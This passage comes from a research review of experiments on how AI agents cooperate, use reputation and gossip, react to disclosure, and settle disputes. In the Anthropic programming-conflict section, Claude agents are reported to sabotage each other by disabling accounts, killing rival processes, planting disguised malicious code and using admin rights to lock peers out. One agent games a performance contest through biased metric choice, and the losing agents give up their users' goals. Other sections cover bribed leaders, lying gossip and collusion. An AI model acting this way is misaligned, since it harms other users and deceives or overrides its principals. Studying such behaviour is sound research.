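Partial monitoring can therefore work even when half of those supplying information are unreliable. It still needs a platform that can exclude agents and a checker that is hard to fool. The simulated agents did not try to deceive the checker directly, and none could return under a new name with a fresh score of 2/3.

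### Gossip

Agents can also warn each other without asking a platform to remove anyone. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that never met the same partner twice. In each meeting, a donor decided whether to give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Only those two agents saw the decision, but the recipient then posted a public message about it, using one of five tones to show approval or disapproval.

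Zhu and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under truthful gossip if δ ≥ *c*/*b*, where δ measures how much agents value future rounds. The same condition applies when everyone can see every decision, so gossip can in principle replace full public monitoring. If recipients lie or donors ignore what they say, everyone may still defect.

Four models with strong reasoning never cooperated without gossip but cooperated in 69% to 100% of meetings with it. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, however. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts. This suggests that reasoning makes a model more responsive to incentives, which can lead to either free-riding or cooperation.

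Reputation worked much better here than in CoopEval. One likely reason is that the messages contained a judgment as well as a fact, which helped the agents agree on what counted as bad behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without saying which meant "good", cooperation fell sharply. Their agents also valued the future much more, with a δ of 0.99 instead of 0.8, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

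To test what happens when agents lie, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Lies that nobody can check are harder to handle. In Ng and Shen's market, the most effective attackers mentioned a real trade and then claimed, for instance, that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. The other agents could confirm the trade but not the motive. In the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived, honest agents traded with each other 29% less than they had when the market contained ordinary cheats. This result again comes from a single run, but it suggests that agents should give more weight to gossip about what someone did than to gossip about why.

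Gossip may not have to reach everyone to sustain cooperation. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained small neural networks by trial and error in a game called Harvest, where agents gather apples that stop growing back if they pick an area bare. Agents can also temporarily stun each other. By the end of training, each agent collected about 50 apples per game without reputation and more than 110 with it, even when agents relied only on what they had seen for themselves. Sharing opinions with nearby agents made sustainable harvesting more consistent. Sharing them with everyone produced the largest harvest but made it less equal, possibly because everyone targeted agents with bad reputations, who then had little chance to recover.

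In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of agents cooperated about 95% of the time with reputation and consistently defected without it. However, Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Defecting earns only 1 more than cooperating, so a good reputation could outweigh the gain from defecting even if other agents ignored it. The experiment shows agents will cooperate if they are built to value their reputation, but commercial agents may not be. It also assumes all gossip is truthful.

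### Cooperation learned from varied opponents

Some agents learn to cooperate without ratings, contracts or gossip. The Google study *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. It wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own score.

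Weis and colleagues traced this to three successive effects. A network that trained against varied opponents learned to adapt during a game. This made it open to extortion, because an opponent could reward it for cooperating while defecting often enough to take more than half of the gains. But when two networks that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training made them cooperate more.

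Two further tests supported this explanation. The networks ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner, and also when they were told at the start who their opponent was. In both cases they had no need to learn to adapt.

This extortion isn't coercion by the definition used here, since it involved only defecting more often. Cooperation emerged between networks with similar abilities, but the same training method taught a network to exploit a weaker one that could no longer learn. An agent from a well-funded firm might exploit a small supplier's agent the same way. The study covers only one game and networks far simpler than a language model.

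Agents may also cooperate because they are alike. Tewolde describes a follow-up to CoopEval in which language models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them. Random similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A dishonest agent could therefore gain another's cooperation just by claiming to resemble it.

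### Limits of small games

In most of these experiments, the agents were told exactly what each choice was worth and had an accurate record of at least some past moves. In the translation deal, the retailer's agent would have to estimate how much careless work costs its principal. CoopEval's scores don't account for the missed defections and false alarms that make cooperation harder to sustain.

CoopEval also told each model to maximise its own points, but real instructions leave open whether an agent should do that. A retailer, for example, is more likely to ask its agent for good translations by Friday at a fair price, without saying whether to withhold payment from a supplier that can't complain. The agent's choice would then depend more on its training, and these experiments measured only part of that influence.

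Models' behavior in well-known games may be a poor guide to their behavior in unfamiliar ones. The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it appears so often in training data. Teo found that the largest Qwen model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests, but generally didn't contribute less when told that the current round was the last. It seemed to have learned the pattern that people cooperate in open-ended games, but not the reason for it.

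The populations were also artificial because agents could not copy themselves, switch to a cheaper model or return under a new name. The experiments therefore did not test the problems that make reputation fragile in theory. In CoopEval, choices affected only the players. If two sellers agreed to keep prices high, they would get a perfect score for cooperation in a game that included only the sellers, even though their customers would pay more.

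## Experiments that change what AI agents can see

CoopEval and similar experiments compared mechanisms. Other experiments kept the rules of a game fixed and changed only what the agents could see. More visibility increased cooperation in some of these experiments and reduced it in others, depending on the model and on what the agents saw.

### Paying the leader, in secret or in public

*When Transparency Backfires*, by Baltaji and Varshney, adapts the human bribery game described earlier for AI agents. In each of its 4,320 games, five copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with the same copy as leader throughout.

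In each round, every player received 10 points and decided how many to put into the pool. Every player then received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points for each point in the pool, depending on the game. In some games, members could also offer points to the leader or to each other, with a private note attached. The leader saw all the contributions, accepted or rejected each offer, and could then fine any member, up to a limit per round. The leader gave up no points to impose fines, and no one received the fined points. Unlike in the human game, the leader could take a player's bribe and still fine that player.

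The prompt told every player to maximise its own earnings. Self-interested leaders received no further instruction. Two-goal leaders were also responsible for maximising the group's combined earnings. Group-first leaders had the same responsibility and were told to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

Without disclosure, members saw only their own results and any payments they made or received. With disclosure, everyone saw all past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. The notes stayed private, and so did offers between ordinary members.

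Luna members tried to buy leniency, and it seems to have worked. Without disclosure, self-interested leaders fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 points if they did. Free-riders who offered payment also received lower fines under two-goal leaders (2.1 points without an offer and 0.4 with one) and group-first leaders (2.3 and 0.7), and these gaps remained with disclosure. Members chose whether to offer payment, so the games with many offers may have differed in other ways, such as how much the leader could fine.

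However, members' later behavior suggests that leniency mattered. When a self-interested leader didn't fine a member who had offered payment, that member continued to free-ride and offer payment 75% of the time without disclosure and 94% of the time with disclosure. When the leader rejected an offer, the member contributed an average of 2.9 points more in the next round.

The table shows each group's total earnings per round, first without disclosure and then with it. A group would earn 50 points if nobody contributed or paid a fine, and 125 on average across the games if everyone contributed fully and there were no fines.

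| Setting | Leader | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments allowed | Self-interested | 92.5 → 98.4 | 83.3 → 81.8 |
| | Two-goal | 84.8 → 88.6 | 75.1 → 74.1 |
| | Group-first | 97.2 → 98.3 | 65.6 → 70.0 |
| Payments allowed | Self-interested | 84.7 → 78.5 | 73.7 → 76.5 |
| | Two-goal | 79.7 → 78.5 | 72.4 → 73.0 |
| | Group-first | 91.8 → 90.0 | 63.2 → 69.0 |
| Payments allowed, plus one scripted free-rider | Self-interested | 72.2 → 61.2 | 60.7 → 58.0 |
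| | Two-goal | 66.7 → 58.5 | 60.2 → 56.5 |
| | Group-first | 74.7 → 72.1 | 61.5 → 56.2 |

When members couldn't pay the leader, Luna groups earned slightly more with disclosure, although the paper doesn't test whether this was due to chance. When members could pay, disclosure lowered earnings by 7% under self-interested leaders and made no clear difference under the other two kinds of leader. With disclosure, Luna members also offered the leader three to four times as much, and leaders imposed smaller fines.

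Disclosure did the most damage when one member was a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. In that case, disclosure lowered Luna groups' earnings by 15% under self-interested leaders and 12% under two-goal leaders. The other members cut their contributions by half or more, and their offers to the leader rose at least ninefold, from 0.05 points per round or less. Earnings stayed roughly steady only under group-first leaders.

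Adding this one free-rider reduced Luna groups' earnings by 15 to 19% without disclosure and by 20 to 26% with it. Part of the loss is the free-rider's own missing contribution, which Baltaji and Varshney estimated by assuming that everyone else behaved as before. Under self-interested leaders, the rest of the loss was 2 percentage points without disclosure and 12 with it.

In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, by contrast, members almost never offered the leader anything, and most kinds of leader imposed higher fines on the few who did. Disclosure helped the Haiku groups that had group-first leaders and no scripted free-rider. When payments were allowed, it raised contributions by 44% and group earnings by 9%. But with the free-rider present, disclosure lowered earnings by 4 to 9% under every kind of leader.

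Haiku's main weakness was poorly judged fines. Under self-interested leaders without disclosure, allowing payments lowered earnings by 11.5%, although hardly anyone paid. Leaders imposed larger fines and members contributed less. Telling leaders to put the group first didn't solve this. With no payments or disclosure, Haiku members contributed 6.2 points per round under self-interested leaders but only 2.1 under group-first leaders. Fines destroy points, so a leader trying to maximise the group's earnings may be reluctant to impose them, which may make free-riding safe for members.

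### Public records that helped

In other experiments, agents cooperated more when others could see what they did. In *SODE* (2026), recording actions publicly raised cooperation by 0.116 in reasoning models, about three times the increase of 0.039 in instruction-tuned ones. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation declined over ten rounds. Revealing everyone's contributions slowed the decline about as much as making 10% of the group "anchoring agents", whose role was to keep cooperation going.

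*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied who could see punishments. Five agents played a public goods game under an elected manager, who saw each contribution and could fine or reward the workers. In one version, everyone learned whom the manager had punished and why. In another, only the punished worker knew. In a third, the punished worker saw that it had lost tokens but not who had taken them.

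The researchers measured how often agents publicly promised one contribution and then made a clearly different one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises when everyone could see the punishments, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively, when punishment was anonymous. Qwen Plus broke about 21% in both cases. The changes are small, and each figure comes from only five runs with no estimate of chance variation.

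Making messages public made a larger difference. In groups with no manager, agents contributed something in 59% of cases when they couldn't communicate, 70% when they could send only private messages, and 92% when they could send public ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages than with none.

Hiding information can also remove something that agents need. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to pass each other information that they could share without losing anything. To test whether competition was hurting their performance, the researchers hid the board that showed each agent's revenue, and also hid public messages and the agents' own earlier notes. The effect varied widely between models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse.

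### Knowing which model a partner runs on

An agent might also see what kind of system it is dealing with. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into one group. The group had to agree on a leader in one game and on members to remove, one at a time, in the other. No agent gained from any particular choice.

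When agents could see each other's model family, they tended to side with those that had the same label. Groups took 30% more rounds on average to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The same happened when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, or replaced them with colours. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels, so the agents were responding to the labels, not to similarities in how their models wrote.

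These agents all had the same goal, so the experiment shows that labels can disrupt coordination, but not that they make agents more likely to cheat in a social dilemma. Seyedin and colleagues revealed model names in a public goods game and found no effect. One likely reason is that each of the five agents in a group ran on a different model, so no two shared a label and there was no faction to join.

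Signs of similarity can also encourage cooperation, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that they work poorly in the three-player public goods game. If an agent's two partners each have an independent 50% chance of matching its choice, both will match it only 25% of the time. In that game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

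Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents while letting the system that coordinates them keep the information for audits. This doesn't have to prevent agents from building reputations. Agents in the unlabelled groups still voted for and against particular peers, so they could tell individuals apart without forming factions. A marketplace could likewise give each supplier's agent a lasting name without showing which model it runs on.

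### Longer records of the past

A longer public record often makes cooperation harder for language models, though in theory it shouldn't. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds they could see from 0 to 80.

Some memory was essential, since six of the seven models contributed to the public pool in 11% of rounds or fewer when they had no history. But beyond a few rounds, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-120B contributed to the pool 75% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 4% of the time when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher whatever the length of the history. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues similarly found that longer reputation records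 worked slightly worse than short ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the visible record was reducing cooperation in the trust game. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the record's content mattered more than its length. An early defection can prompt retaliation, which stays visible and prompts further retaliation.

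Step-by-step reasoning often made this worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it, with 80 rounds visible in both cases. But the researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and also rose in the other three. The problem therefore seems to depend on how a model reasons about the past.

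Training can also make models more sensitive to history. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training stages of seven small open models. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models with only basic pretraining, 8 points in those also trained on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

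In a separate test, the researchers told the trained models that the current round of a public goods game was the last, so there were no future rounds for past conduct to affect. Seeing the record of past conduct still lowered contributions by an average of 12 to 16 points. The effect varied greatly between models, and prompt length may explain some of it, because hiding the record also shortened the prompt. None of the seven models had more than about 8 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

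Showing agents less of their history can also be useful when cooperation is harmful. Baltaji and Varshney report that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) reduced collusion in a long simulation by limiting how much agents could see of their past interactions. This fits the finding that agents with no memory cooperate poorly. It also means that a marketplace that limits memory to prevent price-fixing could weaken honest cooperation.

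### Knowing the other side's payoffs

Knowing the other side's costs and values can help an agent find a better deal or drive a harder bargain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in trade, bargaining and auctions. Agents saw only their own values, a rough indication of the other side's values, or the other side's exact values. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own gains.

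When two agents traded two kinds of goods, the rough information they received showed only which goods the other side valued more. Giving them exact values instead lowered the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91% of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86%. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own share while reducing the total. When there were ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, presumably because good trades were harder to find than with two.

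Full information hurt trade most in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Sellers asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten models offered less relative to what the goods were worth to them, so many pairs that could have gained from a trade failed to agree on one. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the maximum gains when they knew only how the other participants ranked, but 64% when they knew exact figures. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97% to 62%.

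When agents bargained over a single item, exact figures made some models more likely to agree, but the deals were less fair. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agents always agreed when they had exact figures, and agreed 80% of the time when they knew only whether a profitable price existed. But a seller that made the first offer took 99% of the gains, compared with 17% for a seller that responded to the buyer's offer.

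These results partly support selective disclosure. A proof that the retailer's value exceeds the supplier's cost would give both firms the same information as the rough version of the bargaining game, without revealing either figure. Who receives the details also matters. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to a mediator that proposed the trade with the largest total gain, results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with rough information.

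### Why disclosure can backfire

One explanation for the bribery results is that disclosure is of little use to those who can't act on it. Luna members could see a leader favouring those who paid, but they couldn't fine or replace it. They could only contribute less, which hurt the whole group. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because members were equally powerless in the games without payments, where disclosure did no apparent harm.

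Leadership may still have played a part, because Baltaji and Varshney kept the same leader throughout every game. Seyedin and colleagues compared permanent managers with managers whom the workers could vote out. But groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when agents do vote one out.

Disclosure may also teach agents that cheating works. This fits Luna well, since its members offered the leader far more once they could see others' payments and the leader's response. It doesn't fit Haiku, whose members saw the scripted free-rider pay the leader every round and almost never copied it. They did cut their contributions by 38% under group-first leaders, perhaps in response to the free-riding itself, as people do when they stop contributing because others have. Baltaji and Varshney cite a swarm of research agents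 in which open channels spread cheating but also helped other agents detect it and organise against it.

The models may also have handled the longer record badly. Its length alone is unlikely to have caused the harm, because the disclosed history covered all five players instead of one in the games without payments as well. Its contents are harder to rule out, because the record contained more free-riding when members could pay the leader, and Liu and colleagues showed that records full of defection can reduce cooperation. Contributions could have fallen because the models overreacted to such a record or because they learned that cheating is profitable. Only the second explanation gives a clear reason to offer the leader more, so the rise in Luna's payments points to learning.

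Baltaji and Varshney's design can't settle this, because disclosure revealed the members' contributions and the leader's decisions together. Researchers could show the contributions and decisions separately, or replace the real history with an invented one that has just as much free-riding but in which the leader always fines the free-riders. If contributions recovered with the invented history, the leader's leniency would be the main problem, and a marketplace should fix its enforcement before hiding its records. If they stayed low, shorter records might help more.

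## How AI agents settle disputes

Agents can know everything they need to about each other and still have conflicting instructions. Anthropic studied this in an experiment it published in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. The agents had no arbitrator or agreed procedure, so they had to find their own way to end the conflict.

### Three agents and one program

In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite a Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed.

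Whichever model Anthropic used, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by how the conflict ended.

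| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Unsettled | The conflict had not ended after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached a settlement within two hours.

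Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 agents were not always peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. A lockout is coercion by the definition used here. It also shows the other agents that they could be locked out again, so they may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Anthropic notes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

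The agents' permissions made the fight possible. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrator rights and could cut off the other two, though this might harm "real colleagues". If the owner of the fourth machine had not granted those rights, no agent could have locked the others out so easily.

### How the agents made peace

In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Talking may be enough to stop an agent that is only following instructions, which a person can change, but it is unlikely to stop a saboteur.

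The agents then left apologies in text files and in the notes attached to their code changes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly". The agents also removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An apology takes little effort to write, so it proves little on its own, but an agent that removes its own malicious code gives up an advantage, and the others can check that the code is gone.

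In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest, agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, while reminding itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up on what their users had asked for.

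The contest worked as a commitment device because the agents had agreed to it before anyone knew the result. It also ended a conflict that could have left the program unusable for all three users. If the users all worked for the same company, the company might have been satisfied with the outcome.

But the losing users never agreed to a contest. They may have chosen Go or TypeScript for reasons that a performance test doesn't measure, such as which language their staff could maintain. The Rust agent served its own user well by steering the others towards a favourable test. The agents that conceded gracefully gave up a choice that belonged to their users. Asking a human takes longer but leaves the decision with the people who gave the instructions.

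A sensible rule would let an agent stop arguing without permission but require it to ask before abandoning its principal's goal. Similarly, lawyers normally need a client's consent to settle a case. In the translation deal, the translation company's agent could stop arguing about quality at any time, but it would need the company's authority to offer the retailer a 30% refund.

The experiment also does not show whether agents from different developers would make peace as readily. Each episode used copies of one model, which may have helped the agents understand one another, and the agents were not competing for money.

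### Agreeing on a procedure in advance

Firms can decide beforehand how to handle disputes so that they don't have to rely on their agents' diplomacy. Reid and colleagues recommend that the terms for high-value deals name an arbitrator (a private judge the parties choose), set standards of evidence and allow a period for cancellation. Without such terms, each firm can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and the dispute may remain unresolved.

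Cancellation is most useful for mistakes. In an example from the same framework, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, before negotiations began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to notice the error and cancel.

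The drawback is that people review deals more slowly than agents do. If the retailer had 24 hours to cancel its order, the translation company could no longer deliver overnight without risking unpaid work. Cancellation therefore suits large orders where a day's delay matters little and the other side hasn't yet spent much on the job.

An arbitrator also needs to know what the parties agreed. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, is an open standard for recording this. As the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains, it works as follows:

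1. The seller publishes its terms, which can include the governing law and the method for resolving disputes.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document.
3. If the code matches the one the seller quoted, the agent can pay, and the payment record includes the fingerprint.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms and can later prove that they are the ones that applied.

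Nobody outside the deal has to monitor it, and neither side has to trust the other's records. But the AAA says the protocol only proves what was agreed and does not make the agreement enforceable.

The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* gives an invented example. A hospital's agent buys an MRI scanner for $185,000 from a German manufacturer, which delivers a weaker model worth $95,000. The manufacturer's system lists only an "MRI scanner", but the company had signed an authorisation that named the more expensive model. An arbitrator orders the company to deliver the right scanner or refund the price and pay $15,000 in damages.

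The translation deal would be harder to judge because the parties might agree on every word of the contract and still disagree about whether the work was careful, which fingerprints and signatures can't show.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes settling disputes with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The program holds the buyer's money and releases it when certain conditions are met. It serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, on the grounds that nobody can sue an AI agent. This works well for the paper's own example, in which an agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed a computation.

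Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, reply that code can't interpret ideas such as good faith or reasonableness. They add that Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, included arbitrators in his design. Fisher and McCormack run Integra Ledger and the AAA, so they have a stake in the answer. But the translation deal supports their argument, since an escrow program that only counts files would pay for bad translations. It also matters little that an agent can't be sued if its principal can be.

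### A procedure for small claims

Full arbitration would cost more than many agents' transactions are worth. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a cheaper procedure that uses AI arbitrators for small claims. It is an unusually specific working draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, not an adopted standard.

| | Deals up to $1,000 | Larger deals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file a complaint | 72 hours | 14 days |
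| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

The payment stays in escrow until the dispute ends. If the buyer doesn't object in time, the seller gets the money. The arbitrators can also split the money between the two sides. Neither side can choose the arbitrators after a dispute begins, because a random procedure that anyone can check selects them from a list. But SwarmSync.AI controls that list, so users would have to trust the company.

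An agent can raise an alarm, but only its principal can file a complaint or authorise someone else to file one. This leaves the decision to start a dispute with the people who have something to lose, unlike in the programming contest. But someone has to spend time on each complaint, which may not be worthwhile for a $5 job.

A buyer who wins gets the filing fee back, while one who files a frivolous complaint loses all of it. Suppose the buyer would recover the full price *v* by winning and has a probability *p* of doing so. With a fee of 10%, filing pays if

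*pv* > (1 − *p*) × 0.1*v*, which means *p* > 1/11.

A dishonest buyer therefore gains on average, before counting any damage to its reputation, if arbitrators accept more than about 9% of false complaints. A low fee deters such buyers only if the arbitrators are accurate.

### How well language models judge

Language models can be extremely reliable when the facts are settled and the law is clear. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured a passenger, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice determined whether the passenger could receive the full $750,000 for pain and suffering or only $250,000. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, which legal test applied and which party seemed more sympathetic.

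GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. But the experiment's designers decided what counted as correct, and one of the legal tests left room for discretion. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been deliberate attempts to reach a fair result. Posner and Saran warn that a judge who applies rules without regard to the consequences could endanger the rule of law.

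When the law is unclear, models can be swayed by whoever argues best. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 versions of AI judges on 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Suttle and Lillis assigned these advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

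Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the worst judges, but the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of the cases they judged. Human judges also respond to good advocacy, and a judge who ignored all arguments would be useless. Still, a large retailer that could afford a better model to argue its case would have an advantage over a small translation company.

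Some of the best evidence on real disputes comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. To settle a bet, someone posts a bond and states what happened. If nobody challenges the statement within a set period, it becomes final. Otherwise, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that only 558 of about 140,000 events were disputed, or roughly one in 250. A right to challenge can therefore settle most claims without anyone having to judge them.

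The researchers asked five models to decide 259 disputes using only information from before the final vote. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the voters 89.6% of the time, and the worst 71.4%. The voters may have been wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't prove a model was accurate. The voters ruled that Ukraine's president had not worn a suit when he appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and many traders rejected that ruling as subjective. The market on that question had attracted more than $200 million in trades.

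Older tests were less encouraging. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports significant bias in 14 of the 15 models it tested as judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models taking the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board scored below 40% on legal reasoning. Newer models have probably improved, but the tests of GPT-5 and the Polymarket disputes don't measure most kinds of bias or the quality of a written ruling.

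Appeals could correct some mistakes, but only if the new arbitrators don't repeat them. If three arbitrators each make independent mistakes in 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8%, but it will still be wrong in 10% if all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The Polymarket study suggests that this is a real problem, since Qwen Max gave the same answer three times in 96% of disputes but agreed with the voters in only 89%. Asking it again would rarely have changed the result, so an appeal should go to a different model or to a person.

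Arbitrators can also be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce between agents, points out that a third-party agent that judges the work before releasing the money becomes a target. A seller could bribe it or secretly run it. Choosing arbitrators at random makes this harder, unless one party controls many of the candidates.

The American Arbitration Association has so far kept people in charge of its AI arbitrator. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), both parties have to opt in and check that the system has interpreted their submissions correctly. A human arbitrator then reviews the system's decision, changes it if necessary and issues the award. This limits the damage from the system's mistakes, but each case still takes a person's time.

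### Remedies with and without a court

Escrow is the simplest way to carry out a ruling without force. The retailer has already handed over the money, so the arbitrator can release it to the supplier or return it to the retailer without either side's help. But escrow usually covers only the price. If the retailer pays €1,000 for translations and a mistake in a safety warning leads to a €50,000 recall, the arbitrator can return only the €1,000 from escrow.

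A deposit from the supplier could cover more of the loss, but it ties up money. A translation company with 200 open jobs and a €2,000 deposit on each would have €400,000 it couldn't use. Deposits therefore favour large firms unless suppliers can use one deposit for several jobs, but then each buyer could recover less if many jobs went wrong at once.

Refusing further business with a supplier that ignored a ruling costs little and needs no money held in advance. It works best when the parties deal often or when other buyers can see that the supplier didn't comply, as in the medieval system where judges listed unpaid judgments. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance likewise recommends reputation systems and lists of approved or blocked partners for lasting relationships, and escrow for high-value deals. For many small transactions, it suggests checking the goods before or around the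 time of payment, because a later dispute would cost too much.

A court is still needed when the loser refuses to pay and the money set aside for the dispute doesn't cover the debt. In the MRI example, the manufacturer already had the hospital's $185,000, so the arbitrator had nothing to release. The award mattered because courts in more than 170 countries, including Germany, can enforce it under a treaty called the New York Convention. If the manufacturer still refused to pay, collecting the money would require force.

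Courts may also have to decide whether a valid agreement existed. US law recognises contracts that automated agents form. But the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that no binding decision has settled whether an agent accepts a website's published terms on its principal's behalf just by doing business there. A digital signature makes consent easier to prove, but a principal could still argue that its agent had no authority to sign. Consumer protection law can also override terms that both sides accepted.

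Going to court is unrealistic for most small deals. *In Practice* puts the cost of a lawsuit between the American hospital and the German manufacturer at $50,000 to $200,000 and the wait at one to two years. A firm with a €1,000 claim would have to rely on escrow, a deposit or the other side's wish for future business. If nobody can trace the agent's principal, even a firm with a much larger claim may recover only the money set aside before the deal began.

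## How AI agents share and check evidence

Arbitrators and trading partners often have to rely on what other agents tell them. Anthropic ran two experiments on how well its Claude models handle such testimony and published them with the programming conflict.

### One liar and one lone witness

One experiment tested whether an agent could detect a liar. The agent, called the listener, couldn't observe its world but had to make 10 to 15 decisions about it, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, such as the speed of a route, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest reports, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

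Newer models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

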